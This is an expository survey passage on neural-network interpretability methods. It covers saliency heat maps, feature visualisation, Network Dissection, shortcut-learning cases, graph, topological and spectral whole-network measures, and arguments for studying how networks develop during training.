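In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, L was a grid of 14 by 14 squares. For an image 224 pixels wide, each square covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the map may pick out the cat but not the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat from other cats. To recover such detail, they multiplied the grid by a finer gradient-based map. They showed the combined pictures to 43 online workers and asked which of two kinds of object each one showed. The workers were right 61% of the time, compared with 44% for the finer map alone.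 Guessing would be right about half the time, so many of the combined pictures were still hard to read.

### Images made to activate a unit

A heat map applies to one photograph. To show what a unit responds to more generally, researchers can synthesise an image for it. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes by searching for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term, a constant λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, discourages extreme pixels. The researchers started from a blank image and used gradient ascent, repeatedly moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the total. This resembles training, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed.

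Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the idea throughout GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and explained why the search has to be restricted. Without further restrictions, it produces a noisy image that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a real photograph. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, a rule that pushes the search towards more natural images. Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, which removes noise but also weakens edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. A third kind uses another model, trained on real photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most convincing pictures, but it may be unclear how much of a picture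 came from the network and how much from the other model.

A picture of a unit made by step-by-step search reflects the search method as well as the unit. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for each image. At each step they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, they adjusted the image's spatial frequencies and separated its colours. This change gave much better pictures, but they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also changed where the search ended.

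Even a good picture may show only part of what activates a unit. The image for one GoogLeNet unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a·G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

G_a is a list of numbers that records how strongly each pair of feature maps is active together in image a. The fraction is close to 1 when two images have similar lists, so raising C pushes them apart. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so it is polysemantic.

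The counting network has a related problem. If the inputs range from 0 to 1, h1 and h2 are both most active at (1, 1), so their synthesised pictures would be identical. But h1 is also active when only one input is on, and h2 isn't. The pictures would miss this difference because they show only the input that activates each unit most. Olah and colleagues recommended checking synthesised images against real photographs that activate the unit to different degrees.

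### Giving units names

A person still has to decide what these pictures show. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this a major limitation, since the interpretation is subjective and usually comes from the people who invented the method. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced this judgement with a calculation. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. They then treated each unit as a detector for each concept in turn.

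For each unit k, they ran all the images through the network and found the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded. They enlarged the feature map to the size of the image and marked the region M_k where it reached the threshold. Finally, they compared this region with the region L_c that people had labelled as concept c, and added up the results over all relevant images:

IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|

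IoU stands for intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 2,000, and 300 pixels are in both, the score is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to meet it. Stricter thresholds gave fewer detectors but left the ranking of networks much the same.

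Bau and colleagues checked the names on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, using a version trained to recognise places. In the fifth layer, human raters could interpret 194 of 256 units. They accepted the automatic name for 71% of these, compared with 91% for names written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, because the list had few words for the simple patterns there. A unit that responds to something outside the list gets a low score, even if a person would find its meaning obvious.

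This scoring also let them test whether single units are worth studying. They replaced the 256 activations in the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. A network could classify images equally well from the mixtures, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So the concepts were concentrated in single units to some extent, which could not be inferred from the network's accuracy. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, likewise concludes that single units are much more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrary mixtures.

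### Faults found by looking

Defenders of these methods can point to faults that test scores had not revealed. Zeiler and Fergus inspected the first two layers of AlexNet and found that the first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained artefacts, which they blamed on the large four-pixel distance between neighbouring copies of each first-layer filter. They cut the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the distance. Their copy of AlexNet had left the correct class out of its five best guesses for 18.1% of the validation images, and the new version did so for 16.5%. They had also added connections in three later layers, so the first-layer changes may not account for the whole gain.

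In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two systems trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 images. Both systems recognised horses very accurately. The heat maps for one, a neural network, marked the horse and rider. For the other, the heat map for a horse picture was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a mark, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of horses. Cutting out the watermark sharply lowered the system's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the system's answer from "car" to "horse".

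The system that relied on the watermark was a Fisher vector classifier, although people often tell this as a story about neural networks. This older kind of system describes an image with hand-designed features and then takes a weighted sum. Removing the watermark made almost no difference to the neural network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues called such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see their faces. Another of their examples did involve a neural network, which had learned to play a pinball video game with a very high score, yet the heat maps hardly marked the flippers. The network was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch, though a real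 pinball machine would have stopped the game after a few hard nudges.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a fault with more obvious social consequences. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search, and it scored only 82% on a separate test. Grad-CAM marked faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, the score rose to 90%.

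Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that finding such faults by testing alone would be very slow, because nobody can try every possible variation of an image. A picture also lets people use knowledge they never thought to write down. Nobody would list "must not depend on the watermark" among the requirements for a horse detector, but anyone who sees the heat map can tell that something is wrong. In the watermark and nurse cases, researchers suspected a fault after seeing the picture and confirmed it with an ordinary experiment. That makes these cases more convincing than a heat map alone, especially since later tests found that some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. The cases don't show how often people find faults by looking at heat maps, because papers that introduce a method tend to describe the cases in which it worked.

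### What the methods need from images

Each method relies on something that image classification happens to provide.

| Method | What it shows | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient heat map | The pixels to which one score is most sensitive | An image and a class |
| Deconvolution | The pattern in an image that activated a unit | A set of images in which to find strong activations |
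| Grad-CAM | The regions that support one output | An image, an output and a convolutional layer |
| Feature visualisation | A synthetic image that strongly activates a unit | A regulariser that suits images |
| Network Dissection | The listed concept that best matches a unit | Images labelled with a list of concepts |

When a network is trained on labelled images, the labels determine which class each output unit stands for. Simonyan and colleagues therefore knew which unit stood for "dog" before they looked inside the network. They noted that researchers working with a network trained without labels had first needed a separate set of labelled images to find out which unit corresponded to a class.

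All of these methods except Network Dissection also rely on a person to recognise what the picture shows. Suppose a network predicts machine failures from 500 sensor readings. The gradient formula still produces 500 numbers, and the synthesised input for a hidden unit would be another 500, but neither set would form a shape that anyone would recognise. An engineer who knows the sensors might still learn something from them. Lapuschkin and colleagues cite a study in which the explanations for a classifier of gene sequences were patterns of DNA letters, which are meaningful to a geneticist.

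In text, a heat map can colour each word by its importance, but it can't easily show that "not" reverses the meaning of "good", because that is a relation between two words. Synthesising an input is harder still. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so gradient ascent tends to end at a point between words that corresponds to no text. The regularisers don't carry over either. A photograph shifted by a few pixels or turned by five degrees still shows the same thing, but nobody has an equally simple list of changes that preserve a sentence's meaning. Collecting real examples that strongly activate a unit does carry over, and researchers who study language models do this with passages of text.

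### Showing more at once

A single picture shows little of a network that has thousands of units and was trained on a million images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes an early response, a program that shows the activations in every layer while the user moves things in front of a webcam. Users can try many inputs quickly, but they still have to notice and remember what they see.

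Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search for patterns across heat maps. Their method computes a heat map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and groups similar ones, so a person needs to look at only a few groups. For the older system's horse pictures, it found four groups of maps, which highlighted a horse and rider, the watermark in upright pictures, the watermark in wide ones, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also found that the neural network had learned to use the plain blue padding around pictures of the sky as a sign of an aeroplane. The software had added this padding because images had to be square. The researchers had missed the problem when they previously inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

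*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a program that draws the network itself. CNNVis computes each unit's average activation for each class of image, then groups the units in a layer that have similar averages. NETtalk's designers had used the same kind of table of averages to group letter-sound pairings by the units they activated, instead of grouping the units. CNNVis draws each group as a box filled with the image patches that activate its units most, and joins the boxes with coloured bands that show strong positive and negative weights.

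One researcher used CNNVis on a network whose training had stalled, after spending a long time printing out numbers and giving up. The diagram showed that most weights were negative. Every layer after the first receives activations that ReLU has made zero or positive, so the negative weights produced negative sums, which ReLU turned into zeros. A unit whose output is always zero stops being updated in training, and the share of such units grew from layer to layer. He added batch normalisation, which rescales the sums so that they spread around zero, and the error fell to 9.43%, below the 11.33% of the network he had started from. Batch normalisation helps many networks, so the improvement is consistent with the diagnosis but doesn't prove it. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation also makes units harder to name, because it considerably reduced the number of concepts with a detector,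 though accuracy rose slightly.

CNNVis could show this fault because it displays weights and activations across whole layers. The researchers who tested it had helped design it, and three of them co-wrote the paper, so it is hard to know how useful it would be to people who hadn't worked on it. Its groups hide differences between their members, and it shows only one checkpoint at a time.

In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published activation atlases, which apply feature visualisation to combinations of units. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations of a whole layer at one random position in each. A program arranged these million lists of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each square and synthesised an image for each average. The map has regions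 for animals, buildings, food and so on, which blend into each other. In the part of the atlas that supported "great white shark", they noticed something that looked like the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark".

An atlas shows which combinations of activations are common in a layer, but not how the weights produce them. Its averaging hides rare combinations, and reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts some distances. Summit, which Fred Hohman and colleagues also published in 2019, adds the connections. For each class, it diagrams the units that are most active across all the training images and the units in the previous layer that influence them most. The diagram for the tench, a freshwater fish, included units for hands and people because many of the training photographs showed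 an angler holding the fish. A user still has to study ImageNet's 1,000 classes one at a time.

### Recent use in vision research

Grad-CAM is still common in medical imaging, where researchers use it to check whether a network's diagnosis depends on the diseased tissue or on something irrelevant in the scan. Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence, so researchers have to put the patches back in their grid before drawing a Grad-CAM map.

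Other researchers now look for combinations of units instead of studying units one by one. In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues examined DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta had trained without labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations at each position as a mixture of a few items from a list, in this case of 32,000. They interpreted the items partly by looking at images that activated them, much as Zeiler and Fergus had done with units. Some items used for classification were active everywhere in the picture except on the object. A heat map for such an item would highlight the background, and a viewer could easily conclude that the object didn't matter.

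SemanticLens, which Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues published in 2025, does not need Network Dissection's fixed list of concepts. It collects the images that most strongly activate each unit and passes them to a separate model that can compare images with text. A researcher can then type "watermark" and get a list of matching units. Dreyer and colleagues used it to check whether a network that classifies skin lesions relies on the features that dermatologists look for. The names it gives units depend on the second model, which is also a large neural network.

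## Measuring the network as a whole

To make a heat map or a synthesised image, a researcher first has to choose a photograph, a class or a unit. Some researchers avoid this choice by calculating a quantity from all the weights or activations of a layer or network. Such a whole-network measure is usually a number or a short list of numbers, and contains nothing a person could recognise by looking at it.

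The main argument for these measures is that a network's behaviour depends on how its units are connected as well as on what each unit responds to. The half-trained XOR network that computed "at least one input is on" differed from the finished network only in the weight from h2 to the output, so pictures of the hidden units would be the same for both. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) likewise criticise heat maps and feature visualisation because they deal with single predictions, features or units and don't show how a network organises its information overall.

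Researchers can also analyse a network's weights without choosing an input. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, objected that existing methods were restricted to "interrogating the network with input data". Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, had a more practical reason for not relying on data. Companies often use a model that somebody else trained and may have neither the training data nor the test data.

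A measure based only on the weights can't take into account how much each connection is used, which depends on the inputs the network receives. A connection can have a large weight but rarely carry a signal, because the unit that feeds it is rarely active.

### The network as a graph

Mathematicians describe systems such as the brain or the internet as graphs, in which nodes stand for the parts and links stand for the connections between them. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2021) applies this to neural networks. Each unit is a node, and each connection is a weighted link that points towards the output.

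Their first measure is *node strength*, the sum of all the weights into and out of unit k:

s_k = Σ_i w_ik + Σ_j w_kj

The second is *layer fluctuation*, which shows how unevenly strength is spread over the n units of a layer. It is the standard deviation of their strengths, where s̄ is the average:

Y = √( Σ_k (s_k − s̄)² / n )

In the counting network for XOR, h1 has a strength of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and h2 has a strength of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the average and the fluctuation are both 1.5. In the comparing network, both hidden units have a strength of 1, so the fluctuation is 0. The measure therefore distinguishes two networks that give the same outputs on all four binary inputs, and computing it doesn't require running either one.

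Network theorists normally measure unevenness with disparity. They divide each of a node's weights by the node's strength, square the results and add them up. This works when all weights are positive. In a neural network, positive and negative weights can cancel out, as they do for h2, which makes the strength zero and the division impossible. La Malfa and colleagues introduced layer fluctuation to avoid this problem.

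Cancellation also makes node strength hard to interpret. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that a unit passing on a weak signal contributes little and could be removed. The strength of h2 is zero, but without h2 the counting network would output 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. Keeping the incoming and outgoing sums separate (2 and −2 for h2) would prevent this mistake, and *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) does so.

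In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues trained hundreds to thousands of small networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They stopped training many of them early to get networks of varying quality, then sorted the networks into bands by accuracy, with at least 50 in each. The distribution of single weights looked much the same in bad networks as in good ones, but the distribution of node strengths generally spread out as accuracy rose.

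Networks can differ in such a measure and still compute the same thing. The rescaled counting network, with weights of 0.8 and 1.6 into its hidden units, gives the same output as the original for every input. But its units have strengths of 2.85 and 1.95, so its layer fluctuation is 0.45 instead of 1.5. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) criticises measures that use no data for this kind of sensitivity to changes that don't affect what a network computes.

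The 2024 paper brings data back in. It defines *neuron strength* as the sum that a unit computes for an input drawn from the training data:

ζ_k = Σ_i z_i w_ik + b_k

Here z_i is the activation of unit i in the previous layer and b_k is the bias, which the 2021 measures left out. For h2, the four binary inputs give −1, 0, 0 and 1, which shows when the unit is active. The researcher again has to supply inputs, but uses a sample of them rather than one chosen picture.

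### Persistent homology

Topology studies features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces or holes. Persistent homology applies it to data by gradually changing a threshold and recording when these features appear and disappear. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes how researchers have used topology to study networks' architectures, inputs and outputs, activations and weights, and the course of training.

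Rieck and colleagues applied persistent homology to the weights, one layer at a time. They divided the absolute value of every weight by the largest absolute value in the network, so that each connection had a strength between 0 and 1. They then started with the units on both sides of the layer unconnected, added the connections from strongest to weakest, and recorded the strength of each connection that joined two separate groups of units.

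Suppose a layer connects two inputs, x1 and x2, to two hidden units, h1 and h2. The weights are 4 from x1 to h1, −1 from x1 to h2, 2 from x2 to h1 and 3 from x2 to h2. The largest weight in the network is 4.

| Strength | Connection added | Separate groups left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 to h1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | x2 to h2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | x2 to h1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | x1 to h2 | 1 |

The first three connections each join two groups. The fourth has no effect, because its two units are already in the same group. *Neural persistence* combines the distances between 1 and the recorded strengths w:

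NP = ( Σ (1 − w)^p )^(1/p)

With the usual choice of p = 2, this layer has a neural persistence of √(0² + 0.25² + 0.5²), or about 0.56. The sum leaves out the last group, which never merges. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) adds 1 under the root for that group, which would give 1.15. To compare layers of different sizes, researchers divide the result by √(n − 1), where n is the total number of units on both sides of the layer, and then average over the layers.

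Neural persistence is low if strong connections are enough to join all the units, and high if many units join the rest only through connections much weaker than the strongest. It depends only on the weights of the connections that join separate groups, which are a small fraction of the total. A layer that connects 100 inputs to 100 units has 10,000 connections, but only 199 of them join separate groups. The calculation is fast because most of it is sorting the weights.

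Rieck and colleagues trained single-layer networks on MNIST 100 times and found that the measure's values were clearly different from those for random weights. They also used the measure to decide when to stop training without setting aside validation data. Girrbach and colleagues have since found that in the later layers of deep networks, the measure is roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights, which is much easier to calculate.

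Topology can also describe the weights as a cloud of points. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, trained 100 convolutional networks on MNIST and took the 64 filters in the first layer of each. Each filter has 3 by 3 weights, so it can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space. They kept the 30% of the 6,400 points in the densest regions, and these formed a circle. The filters around the circle detect edges at every angle, and rotating an edge through a full turn returns it to its original angle.

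The edge detectors cover all the angles evenly enough to form a closed loop. Zeiler and Fergus could have found edge detectors by looking at the filters one at a time, but they would not have seen the loop. The loop is easier to understand than a value of neural persistence, because a person can look at the filters along it and see what changes.

Athreya and Rosen apply persistent homology to activations. They run a set of labelled images through a classifier and treat each image's activations in a layer as a point. They join points that lie within a threshold distance of each other, and record which images merge into groups as the threshold rises. This shows, for example, the layer at which the network begins to separate cats from dogs, but it requires labelled images of both.

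### The spectrum of a layer

The weights between two layers form a matrix W, a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Multiplying a list of inputs by this matrix stretches some patterns of input and shrinks others. In the counting network, the hidden layer responds strongly when both inputs rise together, but the weighted sums don't change when one input rises and the other falls by the same amount.

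Researchers measure the stretching with the matrix

X = WᵀW / N

where N is the number of rows in W. The eigenvalues of X, which make up its *spectrum*, are the squares of the stretching factors divided by N. The hidden layer of the counting network has eigenvalues of 2 and 0.

The hidden layer of the comparing network does the opposite, responding to the difference between the inputs and ignoring changes that raise both equally, but it also has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The spectrum shows how much a layer stretches its inputs but not which patterns it stretches, so it can't distinguish these two layers. Neural persistence can't distinguish them either, because it uses absolute values and the layers differ only in the signs of their weights and in a bias.

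With thousands of units, the eigenvalues form a histogram whose shape may be informative. Random matrix theory predicts that the histogram for a large matrix of independent random weights will be a single block with a definite upper edge. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared this prediction with trained networks. In small or old networks, such as the digit reader LeNet5, most eigenvalues stayed in the block and a few large ones stood apart, so the signal was easy to tell from the noise. In AlexNet and nearly every other large network they examined, the block had no clear edge, and the histogram had a long tail of large eigenvalues.

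They sorted the spectra they saw into "5+1" phases. The five run from almost random to heavy-tailed. The extra phase is a collapse, in which one or a few eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the matrix contributes almost nothing. They moved a small version of AlexNet from random-like to heavy-tailed spectra by reducing only the number of examples used for each weight update, from 500 to 2.

Martin and Mahoney describe the tail with a power law, which says how common eigenvalues of size λ are within a certain range:

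ρ(λ) ∼ λ^(−α)

Eigenvalues twice as large are a quarter as common if the exponent α is 2 and a sixteenth as common if it is 4, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports exponents between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network designs.

There are several ways to estimate the exponent. The Hill estimator takes the k largest of n eigenvalues, numbered from smallest to largest, and compares them with the next one down:

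α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_(n−i+1) / λ_(n−k)), with i running from 1 to k

For eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and k = 2, the sum is ln(8/2) + ln(4/2), or about 2.08, and α is about 1.96. Four eigenvalues are far too few for a serious estimate, but the example shows that multiplying all the weights by the same number wouldn't change α, because α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

To get one number for a network, Martin, Peng and Mahoney either average the exponents of its L layers or give more importance to layers with large weights:

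α̂ = (1/L) Σ_l α_l log λ_max,l

Here λ_max,l is the largest eigenvalue of layer l. Martin and colleagues expected better networks to have smaller exponents, because a heavy tail indicates correlations between weights at many scales. They tested this prediction by comparing the exponents of hundreds of published models with each model's reported accuracy. The idea of correlations at many scales comes from the physics of materials, where scale means physical size, and they concede that it is less well defined for images and text. They also say it isn't clear whether a single mechanism produces the tails. *SETOL* (2025) tries to derive the exponents from statistical mechanics, several years after researchers began using them.

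### Groups of connected units

An engineer can study a large program one module at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* whether trained networks also divide into modules, meaning groups of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network.

They treat the network as a graph but use the absolute values of the weights. The degree of a unit is the total weight of its connections, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. They score a division into k groups with the *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

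n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total weight of the connections that leave group X_i. A low score means that the groups are well separated.

Suppose x1 connects to h1 and x2 to h2 with weights of 3, and the two crossing connections have weights of 1. Every unit then has a degree of 4. If x1 and h1 form one group and x2 and h2 the other, each group has a volume of 8, and the connections between the groups have a total weight of 2. The n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Swapping h1 and h2 would cut both strong connections and raise the n-cut to 1.5.

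No practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the best division of a large network, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. To divide a network into k groups, they calculate k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connections, use them to give each unit k coordinates, and group units whose coordinates are close together. They used 12 groups, and found similar results with 4, 7 and 10 but not with 2.

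An n-cut can be low by chance, because if a few weights are much larger than the others, some divisions will look good wherever those weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times and calculate the n-cut of each shuffled network. If the trained network scores lower than nearly all of these, its separation depends on where training put the weights, not only on how large they are. In the example, two 3s and two 1s can be arranged in six ways. The lowest possible n-cut is 0.5 for two of these arrangements and 1.07 for the other four. A third of random arrangements would therefore allow a score of 0.5, so that score doesn't show that training produced the separation in such a small network.

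This kind of comparison makes the n-cut easier to interpret, and none of the other three methods includes one in its definition. Without it, someone might mistake the effect of a few large weights for learned structure. But the comparison answers a narrow question, and the answer depends on what the shuffling preserves. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) studied networks with most of their weights removed and shuffled only the remaining weights, so the pattern of connections stayed the same. The trained networks were still easier to divide than the shuffled ones, so the pattern alone didn't account for the result.

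The method of training affects how easily a network can be divided. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, were often easier to divide than all 50 of their shuffled versions. Large networks trained on ImageNet were often easier to divide than 99 out of 100. Most networks of a mid-sized design trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, did not differ this clearly from their shuffled versions. The n-cut can also be low for an uninteresting reason. One type of training sometimes produced n-cuts close to zero because a few units had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues reasonably retrained those networks, since they thought such scores gave little information about the bulk of the network.

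They also tested whether groups form when a task has separate parts. They put two digits side by side in each image and trained some networks to give the last digit of the sum, which requires reading both. Other networks saw the same digit twice and only had to name it. The networks that had to add were easier to divide relative to their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were no lower. This weakly supports the idea that groups of units correspond to parts of the task. Even if a network divided clearly, someone would still have to run inputs through it or switch groups off to learn what each group does.

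### Use on language models

The spectrum is convenient for studying large language models because their weights are often public while their training data is not. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, collected up to 499 such models. A typical language model is a stack of similar blocks, each with seven weight matrices. Zhang and colleagues estimated the power-law exponent of every matrix by applying the Hill estimator to the larger half of its eigenvalues, and called the resulting table of exponents the model's signature.

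To compare two models, researchers take one type of matrix at a time and check whether the exponents of its spectra rise and fall in the same order from block to block. They average the agreement over the seven types to measure how similar the models are, and can assign an unknown model to the base model it resembles most. Other developers made Tulu-3 by training Llama-3.1 further, and the two models have almost identical spectra, with exponents of about 2.85. The spectra of the older Llama-2 are clearly different. Such comparisons could help establish who built a model from whose weights.

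The signature works for this purpose because later training hardly changes it. For the same reason, it seems a poor way to find out what later training did. Developers use that training to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and users notice the difference immediately. If the spectrum is nearly the same before and after, it can't reflect most of what changed.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate a model's test scores by averaging the scores of the models with the most similar signatures. This still requires someone to have tested the other models' outputs. The method may work partly by matching a model with related ones, which tend to have similar scores.

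*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) calculates spectra from activations instead of weights. It measures how many independent patterns account for most of the variation in a layer's activations, and fits a power law to the eigenvalues in order of rank, λ_k ∝ k^(−α). When α is below about 1.2, at least half of the patterns are needed to explain 80% of the variation. Above that, fewer than 10% are enough, so much of the layer's capacity may be wasted. Martin and Mahoney also write their exponent as α, but the two are not comparable, because a few eigenvalues dominate when this exponent is large and when theirs is small.

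### Whole networks and single pictures compared

A measure can cover every weight in a network and still describe only one moment of training. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks*, point out that the measures from 2021 depend only on the network's state at a particular training step. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the choice of step can matter a great deal. In 60 networks trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the circle of edge filters appeared in the first layer after 300 updates, broke apart at 500 and reappeared at 1,500. Someone who pooled the thousands of filters from all 60 networks at update 500 would have reported that there was no circle.

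The table therefore lists a single checkpoint among the things held fixed for all three kinds of method.

| | Heat map | Feature visualisation | Whole-network measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | One output for one input | One unit, or one class score | All the weights or activations of a layer or network |
| What data it needs | The input | None, but a regulariser that suits images | None if it uses only weights; a sample of inputs, sometimes labelled, if it uses activations |
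| What is held fixed | The weights at one checkpoint, and the input | The weights at one checkpoint, while the image changes | The weights at one checkpoint, and the sample of inputs if there is one |
| What question it answers | Which pixels mattered most to this output? | What sort of image activates this unit strongly? | How are the connections or activations arranged, and how does this network compare with others? |
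| What it cannot say | How the network treats other inputs | What else activates the unit, and how later layers use it | What a particular unit responds to, or why the network gave a particular answer |

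## Following a network through training

Researchers usually compute heat maps, synthesised images and whole-network measures from a network's final checkpoint. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, criticised this habit in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient. By "creationism" she means explaining a finished network without considering how it developed. Her first example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans believed that the host bird fed the cuckoo chick out of hospitality to an honoured guest. Saphra argues that it would have been hard to see that the host was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's habit evolved.

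### Leftovers and side effects

A researcher who finds a striking structure in a trained network may assume that the network uses it. Saphra compares such explanations to just-so stories about how the leopard got his spots, and draws some alternative explanations from evolution. A structure may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone. It may be a side effect that never did anything, which is how she describes junk DNA. It may have been needed for another structure to form, as animals had to sense light before they could develop a complex eye. Structures can also compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and its sight gets worse.

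Suppose an XOR network has a third hidden unit that is active whenever at least one input is on, and that this unit reduced the error early in training. If training later reduces the unit's outgoing weight to zero, a synthesised image will still show clearly what activates the unit, even though the unit no longer affects the output. Saphra expects networks to contain leftover units like this because they behave so differently early and late in training. Units in image classifiers that respond to only one class appear to be a real example.

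The obvious test is ablation, switching the structure off to see what changes. Saphra thinks this is necessary but can mislead. Researchers can usually alter only a few units slightly, which may miss the way units work together. The alteration also puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically for unrelated reasons. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gave the example of a unit that ruins a model's French when switched off. The unit may be responsible for French, or it may just interact strongly with the rest of the model. Researchers can also check the training history, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability.

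Saphra limits the argument in two ways. First, watching a network train cannot establish causes by itself. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to appear in nature, and claims about training may need experiments too. Second, some claims need no history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before Darwin, and a researcher can establish that a unit activates for lamps by examining only the finished network. An organ's purpose can seem obvious and still be misjudged, however. Saphra jokingly adds that brains are refrigerators, presumably because some ancient thinkers believed the brain cooled the blood.

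She proposes that anyone who analyses a trained model repeat the analysis at several earlier checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense.

### Asking why a behaviour developed

In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, go further and ask for a science of training. They distinguish the question of why a model gave a certain output for a certain input, which matters to a company that has to vouch for its product, from the question of why the model developed the behaviour at all. An answer to the first may apply to only one set of weights, while an answer to the second could apply to every model that the same kind of training produces.

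Biderman and colleagues want theories that make predictions before the result is known. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a long enough tongue must exist. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. AI researchers can already predict a language model's final error fairly well from its size and the computing power available for training. Biderman and colleagues would like to predict its social biases, safety and tendency to memorise text as well.

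They propose to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- **Predict.** Researchers forecast a property of a model before training ends, such as which passages it will memorise. Nobody can yet do this reliably for individual passages.
- **Intervene.** Developers notice during training that a model is starting to memorise sensitive text, and change the data before it has done so.
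- **Design.** Developers choose a property in advance and construct training that reliably produces it. For example, they might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as women actually work in it. Using that proportion in the training pictures is not enough, and no known method achieves it.

Biderman and colleagues treat these abilities as signs of understanding and say that the goal is an explanation. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why either works. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens their best example, because the laws that predict a model's final error are largely curves fitted to past runs. These laws show that training is regular without explaining much about it.

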